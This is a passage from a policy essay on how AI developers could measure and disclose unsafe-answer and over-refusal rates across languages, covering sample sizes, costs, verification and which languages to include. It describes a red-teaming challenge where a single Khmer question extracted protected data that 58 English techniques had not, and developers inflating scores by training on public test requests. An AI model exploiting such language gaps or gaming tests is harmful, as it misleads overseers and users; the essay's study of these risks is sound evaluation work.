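Suppose that a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 harmful requests in Estonian. Its true unsafe rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 safe answers would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For any number of requests without a failure, the limit is

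highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of requests)

This is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. After 30 safe answers, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

Comparing two languages takes more requests. If p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates, the usual approximation is

requests per language = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the languages do not differ. The value 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To tell a rate of 2% from one of 5%, testers need about 585 requests in each language:

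| Unsafe rates to tell apart | Requests per language | Requests for 24 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 135 | 3,200 |
| 2% and 5% | 585 | 14,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 56,000 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 112,000 |

Existing tests come close to the 585 requests in the second row. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri put 500 requests to each model in each language, which gives about 74% power to tell a 2% rate from a 5% rate. But 585 requests are enough only for an overall rate. Testers who wanted the same precision for each of five kinds of harm would need about 2,900 requests per language and 70,000 in total.

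Asking the same question many times is not a full substitute for writing more questions, because a model that answers a request unsafely once is likely to do so again. The approximate value of repeated answers is

independent answers = requests × repeats ÷ [1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation]

If each of 315 requests is run ten times, and answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,150 answers give only about as much information as 570 independent ones.

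Using the same requests in both languages can reduce the number needed. If every request that fails in English also fails in Polish, about 260 requests would be enough to tell a 2% failure rate from a 5% one. If failures in the two languages are unrelated, using the same requests doesn't reduce the number. Zhang and colleagues found that some requests are much harder in particular languages, so the true reduction is probably somewhere in between.

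Testing many languages also produces false alarms. If a model were equally safe in all 24 languages, comparing each of the other 23 with English would produce about one apparent gap on average. A stricter threshold that accounts for the 23 comparisons would require about 1,140 requests per language, or 27,000 in total. Testers could use fewer requests by starting with 585 per language and running a second test, with new requests, in any language where the model seems less safe than in English.

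### Who should fill in the form, and what it would cost

Sending requests to a model costs little, but paying people to read the answers costs more. A test with 585 harmful and 585 harmless requests in each of 24 languages would produce about 28,000 answers to label. If two people read each answer and each needs two minutes, the work takes about 1,900 hours. Labeling would cost between $36,000 and $101,000 at the $19 to $54 an hour that professionals earned on the multilingual test RTP-LX. Translation and management would add to that. Using an AI judge to label most of the answers would reduce the cost, but people would still have to measure the judge's errors in every language.

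A leading developer could easily afford this, but a university laboratory or small company might not, especially if the cost recurs with every new version. The DSA exempts most small companies from transparency reports and requires language rows only from the largest platforms. An AI rule could likewise require the full table only above a certain number of users and let smaller developers list the languages they have tested. A public institute could also maintain a shared set of translated requests.

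Bommasani and colleagues report a broader objection, that companies may spend money on transparency reports instead of on reducing harm. This is a fair criticism of some platform figures. It is weaker for safety tests, because a developer has to find out that its model gives dangerous answers in Polish before it can fix them.

A reporting duty could also tempt developers to declare a language unsupported. A model may answer fluently in Maltese even if the developer's help pages do not list the language, so the duty should depend on the languages people use with the model.

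Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to decide who is responsible for disclosure. Their developers cannot count conversations on other people's computers or collect reports of incidents there. But they can test the version they release and publish its unsafe and over-refusal rates. A company that offers the model to the public could report use, filters and incidents.

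If that company trains the model further, it should repeat the safety tests, because further training can weaken safeguards. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, covers four models, including SEA-LION, which the research programme AI Singapore built by further training Google's open model Gemma 2. Google can test Gemma 2 in Thai, but its results would not show how SEA-LION behaves. Disclosure rules would do little about a copy that someone alters and runs at home.

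### How to check the figures

Developers could use software to check each file before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend for platforms. The software could look for missing languages and impossible values, such as an unsafe rate of 0.1% from 300 answers, which would mean 0.3 of an unsafe answer. Trujillo and colleagues also suggest cryptographic hashing, which gives each file a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

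Software can also compare figures with outside data. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents and 8.5 million businesses. Google itself states that the number of users should generally not exceed the number of residents and businesses combined. An automatic check could have flagged this figure, but it could not detect a false figure that looked plausible.

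Outsiders have to repeat the tests to find those. Developers may train a model on the requests in a public test, deliberately or by accident, which improves its score more than its behaviour. An independent body could write a large set of requests, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. If a model gave unsafe answers to 1% of the public requests and 5% of the secret ones, the most likely explanation would be that it had been trained on the public half, since the two halves should be equally difficult.

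If testers send secret requests to a developer's own servers, the requests won't stay secret for long. The independent body could replace them after each round or require the developer not to store them. With open-weight models, it could run the test on its own computers.

Native speakers have to check both the translations and the answers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how government institutes shared this work in a later joint exercise. They translated English tests into eight other languages, using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants analysed the answers in their own languages. The institutes used two AI judges instead of one and had people check the judges' labels. They also translated the instructions for the model and the judges to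 see whether the language of the instructions changed the results.

Singapore has also found testers through local institutions. For its latest regional challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), it worked with partners in 14 Asian countries, including universities in Cambodia, Myanmar and Vietnam. More than 80 participants tried, in English and regional languages, to extract protected data from simulated AI apps. A European version could work with a university in each Member State, which would be easier than having one regulator hire readers of 24 languages.

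Such challenges are good at finding weaknesses but do not produce rates that can be compared across languages. In the first, in late 2024, participants looked for cultural bias, and nearly 70% of the incidents they found were in regional languages, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. That percentage depends on how much they tested each language. If they had sent 70% of their requests in regional languages, the rate of incidents would be about the same as in English. A disclosure form therefore needs the number of tests in each language as well as the number of failures.

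Auditors could check a developer's figures with a small sample of new requests. Suppose a developer reports an unsafe rate of 0.5% in Polish, and an auditor finds six unsafe answers among 300. If the reported rate were correct for those requests, the chance of finding six or more would be less than 1 in 200. The auditor's requests might be harder than the developer's, so the result would justify examining the original test but would not prove that the developer had lied.

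Researchers with access to internal data could also check whether the test resembles real use. They might find, for example, that Polish users mostly ask about medicines and debt, while the test is mostly about weapons. Bommasani and colleagues point out that social media companies rarely give outsiders enough access to verify their reports. If AI developers did the same, readers would have to trust the most important figures.

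### What to publish and what to file confidentially

A developer could send its results only to regulators. This would protect it from bad publicity, so it might be more willing to run difficult tests. A developer that must publish its rates of unsafe responses has a reason to choose easy test requests, though common test sets would limit this.

A large disadvantage of confidential filing is that fewer people can find mistakes or act on the results. Trujillo and colleagues noticed the errors in platforms' files because the files were public. Companies and schools choosing a model would also have to depend on a regulator to notice a problem in their language and make the developer fix it.

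The most serious argument against publication is that it would show attackers which languages to use. The 2026 challenge in Singapore suggests that this danger is real. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get protected data out of a simulated app in English, but a single simple question in Khmer worked. This is one person's experience with one app, and if the participant tried English first, practice may have made the Khmer attempt easier. Still, knowing that Khmer was the weak point could save an attacker time.

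But the participant found that weakness without any published figures, and an attacker could do the same. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish overall unsafe and over-refusal rates for every language, and give regulators the detailed results on weapons and cyberattacks. Developers could publish a summary of a serious weakness after fixing it, but there should be a deadline, as there often is when security researchers report software flaws. Otherwise, a developer could keep a problem secret by never fixing it.

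In the United States, a duty to publish might also face a constitutional challenge. Bommasani and colleagues explain that disclosure laws can conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts apply different standards to different kinds of disclosure, but the government generally has to show that the duty is suited to a sufficiently important goal. A requirement to publish a short table of test results would probably be easier to defend than a requirement to discuss a model's social effects.

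### Which languages to include

The EU's 24 official languages are a convenient minimum, but they leave out languages as widely spoken as Arabic. One solution is to add every language that accounts for more than a certain share of a model's use in the EU. The threshold should be low, because 0.5% of 100 million users is still 500,000 people.

The number of users should not be the only criterion. Facebook grew so quickly in Myanmar that a list updated every few years could have missed Burmese at the most important time. Mukherjee and Mathew propose choosing languages by risk:

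risk = f(vulnerability, service impact)

Vulnerability covers conflict, social instability and large numbers of young users. Service impact covers how much people depend on the service and how badly it works for them. The formula does not specify how to weigh these factors, so a regulator would have to decide whether a small community in a war zone should come before a large one in a peaceful country. The formula does at least make regulators consider languages such as Tigrinya, which would rank low on any list based on use.

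A developer with many Moroccan users in France or Belgium should also test Maghrebi Arabic separately, as CDT (2025) did in its research on moderation. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that reporting forms allow extra figures under set conditions, so companies do not have to invent their own formats. Developers could then add rows for a dialect or a mixed language without making the main table harder to compare.

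In the United Kingdom, the list of languages depends on each service's users. The *Draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* from Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends that large or particularly risky services provide enough moderation for the language needs they identify among their UK users and prepare for outside events that suddenly increase the amount of content to review. The codes have been in force since 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ofcom illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*. Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* add measures for responding to crises.

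Ofcom's approach covers languages that the EU's form omits. A service with many Punjabi or Urdu speakers in Britain has to consider those languages, even though neither is official there. The draft also recommends that services set and record targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation. But these measures do not include publishing the number of moderators or the accuracy in each language, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Punjabi speakers get enough protection. Under the DSA, platforms must publish these figures, but no rule defines how many moderators are enough.

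An AI rule could combine the two by requiring developers to identify their users' main languages, set a maximum unsafe rate and over-refusal rate for each, and publish whether the model stayed within those limits. A developer that underestimated how many Punjabi users it had could leave Punjabi out, so regulators would need to check the figures on language use as carefully as the test results.
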